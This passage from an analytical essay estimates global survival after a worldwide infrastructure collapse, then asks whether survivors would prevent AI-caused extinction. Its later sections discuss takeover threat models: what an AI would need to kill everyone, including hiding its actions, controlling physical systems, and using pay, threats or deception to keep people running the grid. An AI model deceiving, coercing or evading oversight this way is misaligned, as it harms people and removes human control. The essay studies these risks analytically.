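| Small farms, China | 384 | 50% | 63% | 80% | 97 |
| Small farms elsewhere | 594 | 50% | 63% | 80% | 150 |
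| Farms of 2 to 5 hectares | 240 | 70% | 74% | 80% | 99 |
| Pastoralists with large herds | 20 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| Total | | | | | About 600 |

The numbers of people on farms come from the farm counts and assumed household sizes used earlier. The shares producing enough food come from household surveys in Africa and a few Asian countries, but the shares for India and China are guesses, as is the 70 percent for larger farms. The 80 percent for water is higher than the share of rural people whose present supply would continue, because many who lost a tap or pump could carry water from a river or a neighbour's well. Only half the pastoralists keep their water because many herds drink from motorised boreholes.

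The table has no row for fishing households because most of those that could feed themselves also farm. Foragers number 250,000 at most, too few to change the total. Some herders also grow crops, but the overlap is only a few million people.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small farms producing enough now | 20% in sub-Saharan Africa, 30% in India and China, 40% elsewhere | 60%, 70% and 60% |
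| Farms of 2 to 5 hectares producing enough now | 50% | 85% |
| Fall in yields | 48% everywhere | 13% in Africa, 16% elsewhere |
| Farm households with water | 30 to 56%, depending on the region | 95% |
| Pastoralists who keep feeding themselves | 3 million | 29 million |
| Total | About 90 million | About 1.3 billion |

The low estimate applies the second-year yield loss for maize to every crop, and the high estimate assumes farmers could avoid half the modelled loss.

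### Why the shares do not simply multiply

Suppose that 50 of 100 households would still grow enough food after yields fell, and 60 would have water. If food and water were independent, 30 households would have both. The number would be 50 if every household with enough food also had water, and 10 if the two groups overlapped as little as possible.

In north-western India, the same deep electric pumps often supply both irrigation and drinking water, so a family would lose its crop and its drinking water together. A family in a wet highland village that has a spring and uses no fertilizer might keep both. Larger harvests also tend to come from fields with more fertilizer, so some families with the most to spare today would lose the most.

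The formula would still be exact if each share described only the households that had passed the earlier tests. But surveys of harvests, inputs and water usually cover different households, so nobody knows those shares. Treating the tests as independent could make the middle estimate too high or too low by a factor of two.

### How many people the land could feed

The world's farmland could feed far more people than the families who live off their own fields. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* estimates that this farmland could meet 115 percent of human food needs even if yields fell to pre-industrial levels. The estimate assumes that people would stop using edible crops for animal feed and fuel, and the paper leaves economics and politics for later work.

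The 115 percent is probably too high. The paper assumes that people would halve the 35 percent of food lost after harvest, but its total seems not to subtract the remaining losses. It starts from 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food a year and divides by about 2.3 to get pre-industrial output. At 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, with 17.5 percent lost and today's 8.2 billion people to feed:

3.8 trillion kg ÷ 2.3 × 0.825 × 4,000 ÷ (8.2 billion × 365) ≈ 1,820 kilocalories a day

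That is a hungry ration for everyone, or 2,100 kilocalories for about 7 billion people.

A second estimate is lower. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, cite estimates that animal feed takes 36 percent of the world's crop calories and other uses, such as biofuel, take 9 percent. If people ate these crops instead, the available calories would rise by about 70 percent, enough for another 4 billion people. The whole harvest could then feed about 9.7 billion (4 ÷ 0.7 + 4). With yields 35 to 48 percent lower, it could feed 5.0 to 6.3 billion. If farmers also left a fifth of the land unplanted, the low end of that range would drop to 4 billion.

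The next table shows how unevenly the food would be spread. Instead of pre-industrial yields, the last column uses the smaller yield losses that Moersdorf and colleagues estimate, with their second-year figures where these differ much from the first-year ones.

| Continent | Months of stored food | Kilocalories per person per day, pre-industrial yields | The same, with modelled yields |
|---|---|---|---|
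| Oceania | 13.2 | 7,400 | 9,200 |
| North America | 9.7 | 5,500 | 6,900 |
| South America | 5.0 | 3,300 | 3,700 |
| Asia | 3.4 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Africa | 1.7 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Europe | 6.9 | 1,300 | 5,100 |

Whether Europe could feed itself depends almost entirely on the assumed loss of yield. The older study assumed European productivity was seven times the pre-industrial level, which implies a loss of 86 percent, while the newer model gives 44 percent. With the larger loss, 280 million Europeans and 160 million Africans would have to move, mostly to North America. The older study relies on work by Abdelkhaliq and colleagues for its claim that sailing ships could carry them. If the loss were 44 percent, Europe could feed itself and only Africa would fall short. Africa's population has also grown by roughly a quarter since 2016, so its food per person would be even lower unless its harvests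 had grown as much.

Later studies from the same circle of researchers looked at even worse disasters, in which smoke also blocks much of the sunlight. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, concluded that everyone could eat, given minimal preparation. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, were more cautious, finding that farmers with draught animals could feed over half of humanity by the fourth year of a severe nuclear winter. Many people would die before then unless they had other food.

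Far fewer people would get food than the land could feed. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimates that losing just 10 percent of agricultural output could kill about 500 million people. Giving animal feed to people instead could cover that loss several times over. People would die because food prices rose beyond what they could pay while others kept buying meat and fuel.

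### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

The claim that a year without the grid would kill 90 percent of Americans, which politicians and campaigners often repeat, goes back to a novel. The House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009) records a July 2008 hearing where Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished thriller. In the story, a nuclear explosion high above the country destroys its electronics. A year later, 90 percent of Americans are dead, only 25,000 people are alive in New York City, and the hill towns of North Carolina have lost 80 percent of their people.

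Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission Congress had set up to study such attacks, replied that it was "in the correct range". Graham acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million losing its infrastructure. He thought the remaining 10 percent, or 30 million people, was probably about the number a basically rural economy could support.

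People soon repeated the number without mentioning the novel. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) that an electromagnetic pulse could kill nine out of ten Americans. A year later James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, gave a Senate committee two estimates, two-thirds and 90 percent, and referred to the commission's 2008 report (Power Magazine's *Expert*). Commission member Lowell Wood gave the commission's estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. But he also said that most Americans would die if the outage lasted more than a year.

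Graham's comparison with a rural past only weakly supports the 90 percent estimate. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and 50 million in 1880, when farms still relied on horses. It exported grain in those years, so its land could have fed more people. Today's farmers also have better crop varieties and know more about soil and disease, although few of them own working horses.

Still, very high death rates are possible. Graham agreed with Bartlett that an average city has about three days of food. Blouin and colleagues also found that a year-long recovery could bring famine. The United States would have enough grain, but much of it would not be where people needed it.

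### How long stored food would last

García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the world's food stocks would last about six months. The older estimate in the table above is about four months. Neither figure shows how much food a particular town could reach. The older study divided the world's stocks among continents according to how much grain they grow, instead of counting what each had in store.

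Cropper and Harwell (1985), in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, made one of the few comparisons between countries. They divided each country's stored grain by what its people would eat:

days of food = grain in store × energy per kilogram ÷ (people × grain energy per person per day)

India had 10.8 million tonnes left over just before the harvest in 1980. With 685 million people eating 1,500 kilocalories of grain a day, that would last:

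10.8 billion kg × 3,420 ÷ (685 million × 1,500) ≈ 36 days

At an average time of year, India had enough grain for 113 days, Nigeria 137, Kenya 141, China 274, Argentina 586, the United States 1,290 and Canada 1,935. The season could matter as much as the country. Just before harvest, Argentina had only enough for 66 days and Brazil for 17.

Stocks have changed a great deal since then. India's government has held more than 50 million tonnes of grain for much of the past few years. By the same formula, 50 million tonnes would feed India's present 1.46 billion people for 78 days. Richards (2025) estimates in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that stored food in the United States would last 21 to 22 months from September, before most of the maize and soybean harvest, and almost 70 months from December. Richards assumes that Americans would ration the food, waste little and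 give none to animals, and that roads and power would still work.

Both studies assume that no new crops come in. But losing infrastructure would not destroy crops already in the fields, so a blackout just before the harvest might be easier to survive than one in spring, if people could harvest by hand or with the remaining diesel.

Poor distribution would shorten these times. Cropper and Harwell calculate that if India had only its pre-harvest stocks and no crops for a year, at most 82 million people could live on them, eating 1,233 kilocalories of grain a day. Feeding everyone for the first two weeks would reduce that by 26 million, because 685 million people would eat as much in 14 days as 26 million would in a year. If 2 percent of the population ate or hoarded 3,000 kilocalories a day, 28 million fewer people would survive. Saving the greatest number would mean refusing food to most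 people from the first day, which hardly any government would or could do.

### Four countries

Qatar, the United States, India and Uganda would face very different dangers. The land figures below are approximate.

| | Qatar | United States | India | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland per person | Under 0.01 hectares | 0.5 hectares | 0.1 hectares | 0.2 hectares |
| Main food reserve | Imported food in warehouses | Maize and soybeans in farm and commercial silos | Government rice and wheat | Crops in household stores and in the ground |
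| Distance from farm to eater | Mostly overseas | Often over 1,000 kilometres | Usually tens to hundreds of kilometres | Most people live on or near a farm |

**Qatar** would run out of water before it ran out of food. Nearly all its drinking water comes from desalination plants, and its reservoirs hold roughly a week's supply. About 25,000 people lived there in 1950, compared with around 3 million now, so perhaps one in a hundred could live on water from the old wells. The nearest large river is more than 600 kilometres away across desert. Qatar's best hope would be to use its natural gas to restart one power station and one desalination plant, which might keep most people alive long enough to leave by sea. Singapore also imports nearly all its food, but it has plenty of rain. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment for Singapore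 of how food shocks could affect import costs, but during infrastructure loss there might be nobody to import from.

**The United States** would struggle to move food to its cities. New York's 8.5 million people would need about 5,000 tonnes of grain a day. An ox cart covering 20 kilometres a day would take 80 days each way between Iowa and New York, so supplying the city would take about 800,000 carts carrying one tonne each. Barges and sailing boats could carry much more through the Great Lakes and along the rivers, so towns near those routes would have a better chance. Phoenix, in the desert, would lose much of its water as soon as the pumps stopped. In the north, many people would freeze in unheated homes, although ALLFED has shown that people can turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove. Deaths would probably be fewest in small farming towns with shallow wells, grain silos and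 few refugees.

**India** has far shorter distances but much less food to spare. It harvests about 350 million tonnes of grain and pulses a year. After a 32 percent loss, this would supply about 1,530 kilocalories per person per day, before subtracting seed and spoilage. Milk, potatoes, oil and sugar would add a few hundred more. In the late 1970s, the average Indian's food supply was 1,889 kilocalories a day, so a large part of the population could survive if people shared the food. Without sharing, deaths would fall heavily on landless labourers and people in the big cities. Farmers in the north-west, where the government gets much of its grain, could lose their dry-season crop without pumps to irrigate it.

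**Uganda** would lose few of its crops, because its farmers use almost no fertilizer and many areas have two rainy seasons. The estimate of 1.7 months of stored food for Africa probably understates what Ugandan villages have, since cassava keeps in the ground for a year or more and bananas ripen all year. But roughly 1.5 million Ugandans have HIV, and most of them need daily drugs. Without the drugs, many would die within a few years, even in villages with enough food. More children would die of malaria, and refugees who depend on food aid would be in danger much sooner. Kampala would be badly short of food, but many of its people have relatives with land, and some could walk to them within a week.

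### When people leave the cities

Most people in a large city would have to leave or starve once the shops and warehouses were empty. If ten million people walked 20 kilometres a day for three days and spread out evenly in every direction, there would be about 880 of them per square kilometre. A square kilometre planted entirely with unfertilized maize can feed about 420. If they reached 100 kilometres, there would still be 320 newcomers per square kilometre, plus the people already living there.

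They would also arrive hungry, probably months before the next harvest. So a farming family near a big city could be in more danger than a poorer family far away with a smaller harvest. The middle estimate of 600 million doesn't account for this, and many of the families it counts in India and China live within a few days' walk of a city.

Where there is spare land, newcomers could instead increase the harvest. A worker could dig a hectare in about two months, eating 0.7 kilograms of maize a day, or 42 kilograms in total. If that hectare would otherwise go unplanted, the work could add 900 kilograms to the harvest. Whether villagers took people in would depend on how much food they had left and whether they trusted the newcomers to stay and work.

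Studies of earthquakes and floods often find that people help each other, but in most of those disasters survivors could expect outside aid. In *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk*, Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) argue that existing disaster psychology assumes stable institutions and a coordinated recovery, so it is a poor guide to a collapse that lasts for years.

#### Seized harvests, eaten seed and epidemics

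Armies and governments could take food from farmers to feed soldiers and cities. In Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, the Soviet government took so much grain that around four million people died, most of them in farming villages, while many city workers still received rations. Seizures on that scale would shift deaths from the cities to the farming families who appear safest in the estimate. Even a small levy could be fatal, because a family producing 2,700 kilocalories a day per adult man would fall below its needs if it lost a tenth of its harvest.

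Hungry families might also eat their seed. The 20 kilograms of maize needed to plant a hectare would feed an adult man for 29 days, while the harvest from that hectare could feed him for three and a half years. A family that expected to starve before the harvest, or to lose it to thieves, might still eat the seed.

Epidemics could kill well-fed people too. Refugees without toilets or soap would crowd around the remaining wells, where cholera and dysentery could spread easily. Measles would return within a few years as the number of unvaccinated children grew. If farmers fell ill at planting time, the next harvest would be smaller.

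#### What could save more people

Rationing could keep many people alive until the first harvest if local officials took control of the grain stores within days. They could run the rationing with paper, scales and guards, as long as people believed the shares were fair.

Giving animal feed to people would help most in the countries that export grain. García Martínez and colleagues report that Argentina's crops contain enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population. Americans turned enough maize into ethanol in 2022 to feed another 600 million. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed to produce one calorie of food, and cattle more than 30, so farmers would have good reason to slaughter most grain-fed animals early. Richards estimates that even with working factories, Americans could preserve only about 30 percent of the calories in their livestock, enough to feed the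 country for about six weeks.

Relearned skills would help more slowly. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* points out that most of the people who would have to farm by hand have never done so and are not used to physical work. The world has one head of cattle for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, far more than the one draught animal per 7.4 hectares typical of pre-industrial farming, but most of these cattle have never pulled a plough. Villages with older people who remember farming with oxen would have an advantage.

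### How many would probably live

Nobody has modelled how many people would survive a worldwide infrastructure loss. The estimate below divides the world's population into 3.4 billion rural and 4.8 billion urban people, using each country's own definitions, and assigns each group a survival rate based on judgement rather than measurement.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural people who live | 25% | 60% | 95% |
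| Urban people who live | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Survivors | About 1 billion | About 3 billion | About 7 billion |

In the low case, governments collapse within weeks, refugees and armed groups strip much of the countryside, and power stays off for years. In the middle case, the power also stays off, but many districts ration their food and protect their seed. The high case requires recovery to start within about a year, with enough fuel and order to move grain to the cities before then. Even in the low case, far more people survive than the 90 million who could fully feed themselves by the lowest estimate. Many families could live for a long time on less than 2,500 kilocalories a day per adult man, as many do now, and some would get food from neighbours.

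The answers to the three questions therefore differ by billions of people:

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many feed themselves now? | 0.75 billion | 1.15 billion | 1.55 billion |
| How many could the same farmland feed without industry? | 4 billion | 6 billion | Everyone |
| How many would probably live? | 1 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |

The first row is a little higher than the earlier figure of just under a billion because it includes herders and farms of 2 to 5 hectares. In the middle case about 5 billion people die. Roughly three-quarters of them are from cities, although many die on the road or in villages they walked to. The land could have fed about 3 billion of those who die.

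## Whether survivors would stop an AI from causing extinction

If three billion people lived through an infrastructure loss, as in the middle estimate, it would be the worst disaster in history and still be far from extinction. In the debate about AI risk, some people find this reassuring. They argue as follows about a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests:

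1. Infrastructure loss mainly kills people who depend on infrastructure.
2. Many others would live, on every inhabited continent.
3. Humanity dies out only if no group anywhere survives and recovers.
4. So an AI that caused infrastructure loss and did nothing more would not cause extinction.

The first step is only roughly true, because refugees and armed groups could ruin farmers who have never had electricity. The second is much more reliable. Even at the low estimate, about a billion people would survive, and 99.9995 percent of them would have to die to bring the number down to 5,000. The conclusion therefore holds for infrastructure loss alone, but it doesn't account for what the AI would do next.

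Forecasters made similar arguments in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where they and experts debated and estimated the chances of various disasters. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who called the difficulty of killing nearly everyone perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI. The median expert put the risk of extinction by AI at 3 percent by 2100, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. Participants still considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, perhaps because it could keep acting against survivors.

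Those forecasts predate ChatGPT. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems pursuing their intended goals.

### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, tested the argument in detail. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this by looking for such a scenario.

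The researchers asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being. They examined three dangers that people often describe as threats to the species: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The results differed:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction.
- **Pandemics:** They could not say whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves.
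- **Climate change:** Ordinary warming would leave places where people could live. Deliberate heating far beyond that could in principle leave none, which the team called a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what part an AI would play.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as its objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but opposes halting AI development because people value its likely benefits.

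RAND's study therefore only partly supports the survivors argument. Its numbers show that extinction is hard to cause, since a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team examined only three routes to extinction, and the difficulty of those three is little evidence about other routes. The team did not examine infrastructure loss or an AI that crowded people out by building its own industry.

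RAND also looked at the dangers mostly one at a time. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledge a capable adversary might combine several, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Infrastructure loss could make a second disaster deadlier by closing hospitals and stopping vaccine production. But it would also ground aircraft and stop most ships, which would leave many communities more isolated and slow the spread of disease.

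### Would the survivors die out on their own?

Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, asked whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government for more than six months. This is close to infrastructure loss. Her three cases differ in how many people the initial catastrophe kills.

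| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed at first | 50 percent | 90 percent | 99.99 percent |
| Left alive | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change |
| Likely to live on | Tens of millions or more | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens of thousands after some decades |
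| Extinction | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The low estimate for infrastructure loss is about a billion survivors, which is close to the start of Case 2 but without the cooling.

Rodriguez's reasoning relies heavily on a "grace period", when survivors live on leftover food, fuel and medicine while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. The supplies would last several months to a year if billions of people shared them, and she expects violent competition to follow. With only 800,000 survivors, the supplies would last until they spoiled.

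She also estimates that the world has one to two billion subsistence farmers and expects at least a tenth of them to be able to carry on. That total seems to include nearly everyone on small farms, only about half of whom grow enough food for themselves. But a tenth is a cautious share. It amounts to 100 to 200 million people, close to the low estimate of 90 million who could keep feeding themselves fully.

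Explorers' deaths are evidence against Rodriguez's view. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where they didn't know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books, and that she found almost all the knowledge the explorers lacked in a single survival handbook. But learning a skill while hungry is much harder than reading about it, so the people who already farm are a better reason for optimism than the handbook.

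#### Many groups, or one fate

Rodriguez also calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If the survivors live in separate groups and each group's fate is independent of the others:

chance of extinction = (chance that one group dies out)^(number of groups)

The table applies this to the 800,000 survivors of Case 3.

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
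|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99 percent | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99 percent | 45 percent |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90 percent | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80 percent | 17 percent |

Many small groups can be safer than a few large ones because each group is another chance for someone to survive. Rodriguez thinks a 99 percent chance of dying out is too pessimistic for a group of 10,000, and that 90 percent is the highest reasonable assumption.

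All this depends on independence, as she acknowledges. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of something that would kill every group. Then:

chance of extinction = 0.05 + 0.95 × (chance that one group dies out)^(number of groups)

With 800 groups, the second part is almost zero, but the total never falls below 5 percent however many groups there are. Droughts and local epidemics rarely have a single worldwide cause, but an AI that stayed active after the collapse could be such a cause. The calculation is therefore much less reassuring about an AI than about a natural disaster.

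#### What happens later

The analysis leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe and of centuries of stagnation. Critics argue that this omits much of the danger, since survivors might regain powerful weapons before treaties and stable governments, and might fight out of fear or revenge even with enough food. Rodriguez, who calls the work a first step, discusses fighting just after the collapse but spent only an hour or two on that question in each of two cases.

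In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Humans have survived natural dangers for between 100,000 and a million years. If such dangers had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the species in any year, the risk over 2,000 years would be about 2 percent.

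But this estimate covers only natural dangers. After an asteroid strike, survivors would not normally expect another soon. If an AI caused the collapse and kept running, survivors would still face the same danger.

### How few people are enough

In biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to last. Flather and Stephens (2011) trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Shaffer, who defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years despite foreseeable bad luck, including runs of deaths, poor seasons, harmful genes and natural disasters.

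A different standard gives a different number. Estimates for animals and for people range from 22 to more than 5,000.

| Source | What it covers | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Traill and Brook (2007) | 212 species, from published studies | Median of 4,169 |
| *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* | 1,198 species, with a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years | Median of 1,377 |
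| Rodriguez | People repopulating the world | 100 to 1,000 |
| *Mars Colonization*, citing Impey | People in a lasting colony off Earth | At least 5,000 |
| *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* | A simulated Mars settlement over 28 years | 22 |

The figure of 22 is so low because the simulation counted a settlement as a success if it kept at least ten people for 28 years, about one generation.

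#### From genes to people

Much of the remaining disagreement is about genes. In a small population, relatives have children together and some gene variants disappear by chance. Geneticists measure this with the effective population size, which is usually well below the number of people because children, the old and the childless add little or nothing to it. An uneven balance of the sexes lowers it further:

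effective size = 4 × fathers × mothers ÷ (fathers + mothers)

Each generation, a population loses a share of its genetic diversity equal to 1 ÷ (2 × effective size). At an effective size of 50, it loses 1 percent a generation, or about 10 percent after ten generations. At 500, it loses about 1 percent after ten. Effective size is smaller when the numbers of fathers and mothers are unequal. A population of 50 fathers and 50 mothers has an effective size of 100, but one of 10 fathers and 90 mothers has an effective size of only 36.

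*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters, describes a 1980 rule. An effective size of 50 is supposed to prevent harmful inbreeding in the short term, and 500 is supposed to preserve the ability to adapt in the long term. Other biologists want to double both figures.

To convert these into numbers of people, imagine a village of 300 in which 50 men and 50 women are of an age to have children. If some couples have many children and others none, the effective size might be half of 100, or one-sixth of the village. At that ratio, the rules imply these totals:

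| Purpose | Original rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful inbreeding | 300 people | 600 people |
| Adapting over the long term | 3,000 people | 6,000 people |

This explains much of the spread in the estimates for people. In the interview, Wiblin and Harris say about 300 people would be enough to rebuild the species, which matches the short-term rule. The estimate of 5,000 for a space colony is closer to the long-term rule. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports similar figures for animals, 500 to guard against inbreeding and 5,000 for long-term success.

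#### Do people follow the same rule?

Bradshaw, an ecologist, writes that nobody is entirely sure whether humans follow the same rule as other species, but that populations below several thousand often die out. Flather and Stephens doubt that a single threshold can apply to all species. People can store food, care for the sick and move to another climate, so the median threshold for animals is probably too high for humans.

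Falling below the minimum does not make extinction certain, either. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly. The Matis of Brazil recovered from a low of 87 people. But both groups survived, and small groups that died out left no descendants to study.

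Labour may run short before genetic diversity does. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) compares the hours settlers have for work with the hours they need to stay alive. Larger groups have an advantage because many people can share one workshop or tool. Small groups on Earth are also vulnerable to labour shortages. A village of 50 could lose its harvest if a few adults fell ill at planting time.

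If only infrastructure were lost, the choice between 300 and 6,000 would hardly matter, because even the low estimate of survivors is more than 150,000 times 6,000. The choice matters more for the idea that uncontacted peoples guarantee human survival. Most of their groups probably have far fewer than 300 people, and few could easily find one another. Farming districts in remote highlands would be a much stronger safeguard.

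Once a population starts growing, it can recover quickly. At 1 percent a year, 5,000 people would become eight billion in about 1,400 years. At 2.2 percent, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, it would take about 660 years.

### If the AI stays in control

RAND's critics object that its test is too demanding. An AI could take control without killing everyone, as conquerors do. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI with lasting control would not need to hurry, so extinction could come centuries later by means nobody has examined.

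Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long time:

chance of extinction = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, the total risk is about 10 percent after a century and 63 percent after a thousand years. The survivors' numbers and wide dispersal give no protection if the AI can wait. But this calculation assumes that the danger never ends. The risk would stop accumulating if the AI broke down, changed its goals or left people alone.

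#### Extinction as a side effect

RAND concluded that extinction in its three scenarios required an intention to cause it. Other writers think people could die out without that intention, as many animals have when farmers cleared their habitat. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an AI might ignore people in remote places because they posed no threat, but its industry would still affect them. The effects could include waste heat and the loss of land to factories and power plants, and unlike the effects of a bomb, they would not be limited to a certain distance.

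The danger depends mainly on how long the AI's industry keeps growing. Built-up areas cover roughly 1 percent of the world's ice-free land. If the industry covered the same area and kept doubling, it would cover all of that land after seven doublings (1 percent × 2⁷ = 128 percent). This would take 175 years at one doubling every 25 years, or seven years at one doubling a year. Farmers and foragers would be in trouble well before the last doubling, when about half the land would still be free.

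*But why would the AI kill us?* gives another reason, which is that an AI could use the energy in plants and animals. Its figure, given from memory, is that burning the living things on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. A rough check gives a similar answer. Land plants contain about 125 million joules per square metre on average, and sunlight brings about 16 million a day, so the plants hold as much energy as about eight days of sunlight. An AI that could wait a little over a week would gain almost nothing by burning them, and building over their land would be a far larger threat.

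#### How much would it cost to spare people?

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Its guess is that about half of all people would die, on average, and that there would be a 25 percent chance of human extinction within 300 years.

| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Chance |
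|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent |
| An active motive to kill or drastically alter people | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent |

Industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to keep people alive. But the reason could be very weak, because sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. The notes put the chance of at least a slight motive at 85 percent, and the chance that a slight motive would be too little at 20 percent:

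0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

In about 70 percent of takeovers, slight concern for humans on the AI's part would be enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth. Greater concern or slower expansion would improve the odds a little more.

A reader who commented on the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With 12.5 percent, the same calculation gives 10 percent instead of 68. Both figures for concern are guesses about the motives of systems that nobody has built, so the calculation shows what the disagreement is about but cannot settle it. The calculation does not use the number of farmers in the world.

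### An AI needs electricity too

An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need power, cooling and replacement parts. If it destroyed the grid, it would cut off its own power. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. According to The Sociable, RAND researchers wrote that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Solar panels might keep some data centres going for years, but nobody would be making new chips. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59 percent would still work after five years, 35 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty. By then, the human population might be growing again. An AI that attacked infrastructure too early would probably stop running long before humans died out.

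The AI could avoid this by leaving part of the grid intact and using pay, threats or deception to get people to run it. But those workers would have to stay alive for as long as the AI needed them, and they might be able to switch it off.

Otherwise the AI would need an industry that runs without people, including mines, power stations, chip factories and repair crews. No such industry exists in late 2026. Robots can do particular jobs on production lines, but people still build, repair and supply them. A few capable robots would not be enough, because a chip factory depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, and a missing part from one of them can stop production.

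The limits of current software are also an obstacle, though they may be a smaller one. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, evading oversight, gaining access to physical systems and resisting shutdown. That judgement dates from early 2026, and models have improved quickly since. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

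Neither obstacle is permanent. A misaligned AI that plans well might cooperate with people until robots could replace them, so its present dependence on people would give it a reason to delay an attack as well as a reason not to attack. The value of having survivors therefore depends on when the infrastructure fails.

| When infrastructure fails | What the AI still needs | What happens to survivors |
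|---|---|---|
| Before it has an industry of its own | Power and chips that people supply | They probably outlast it |
| While people run part of the industry for it | Human workers | Some live at least as long as it needs them |
| After its industry can run without people | Nothing from people | Their fate depends on its goals and how much it builds |

The survivors argument is convincing in the first row, weaker in the second and of little use in the third. In the third row, the AI would hardly need to attack the grid, because it would already have most of the power it could gain by doing so.

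### Survival without control

People could also lose control to AI without a blackout. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that AI could disempower humanity and cause its extinction, either quickly through a rogue system or gradually, and thinks this could be more likely than not. In a gradual loss of control, farms and power stations might work normally for decades while people had less and less say over them, and the ability to grow food without industrial inputs would not protect against that.

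Even if some people lived on indefinitely, they might never regain control of their future. Many philosophers and AI researchers consider this nearly as bad as extinction. They usually give the same reason the philosopher Derek Parfit gave for considering extinction much worse than the deaths of 99 percent of people, which is that humanity would also lose all its future generations. If an AI tolerated a few thousand villagers, they could have descendants, but those descendants could build only what the AI allowed. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests that remote people might be safe only as long as they did not start rebuilding civilization.

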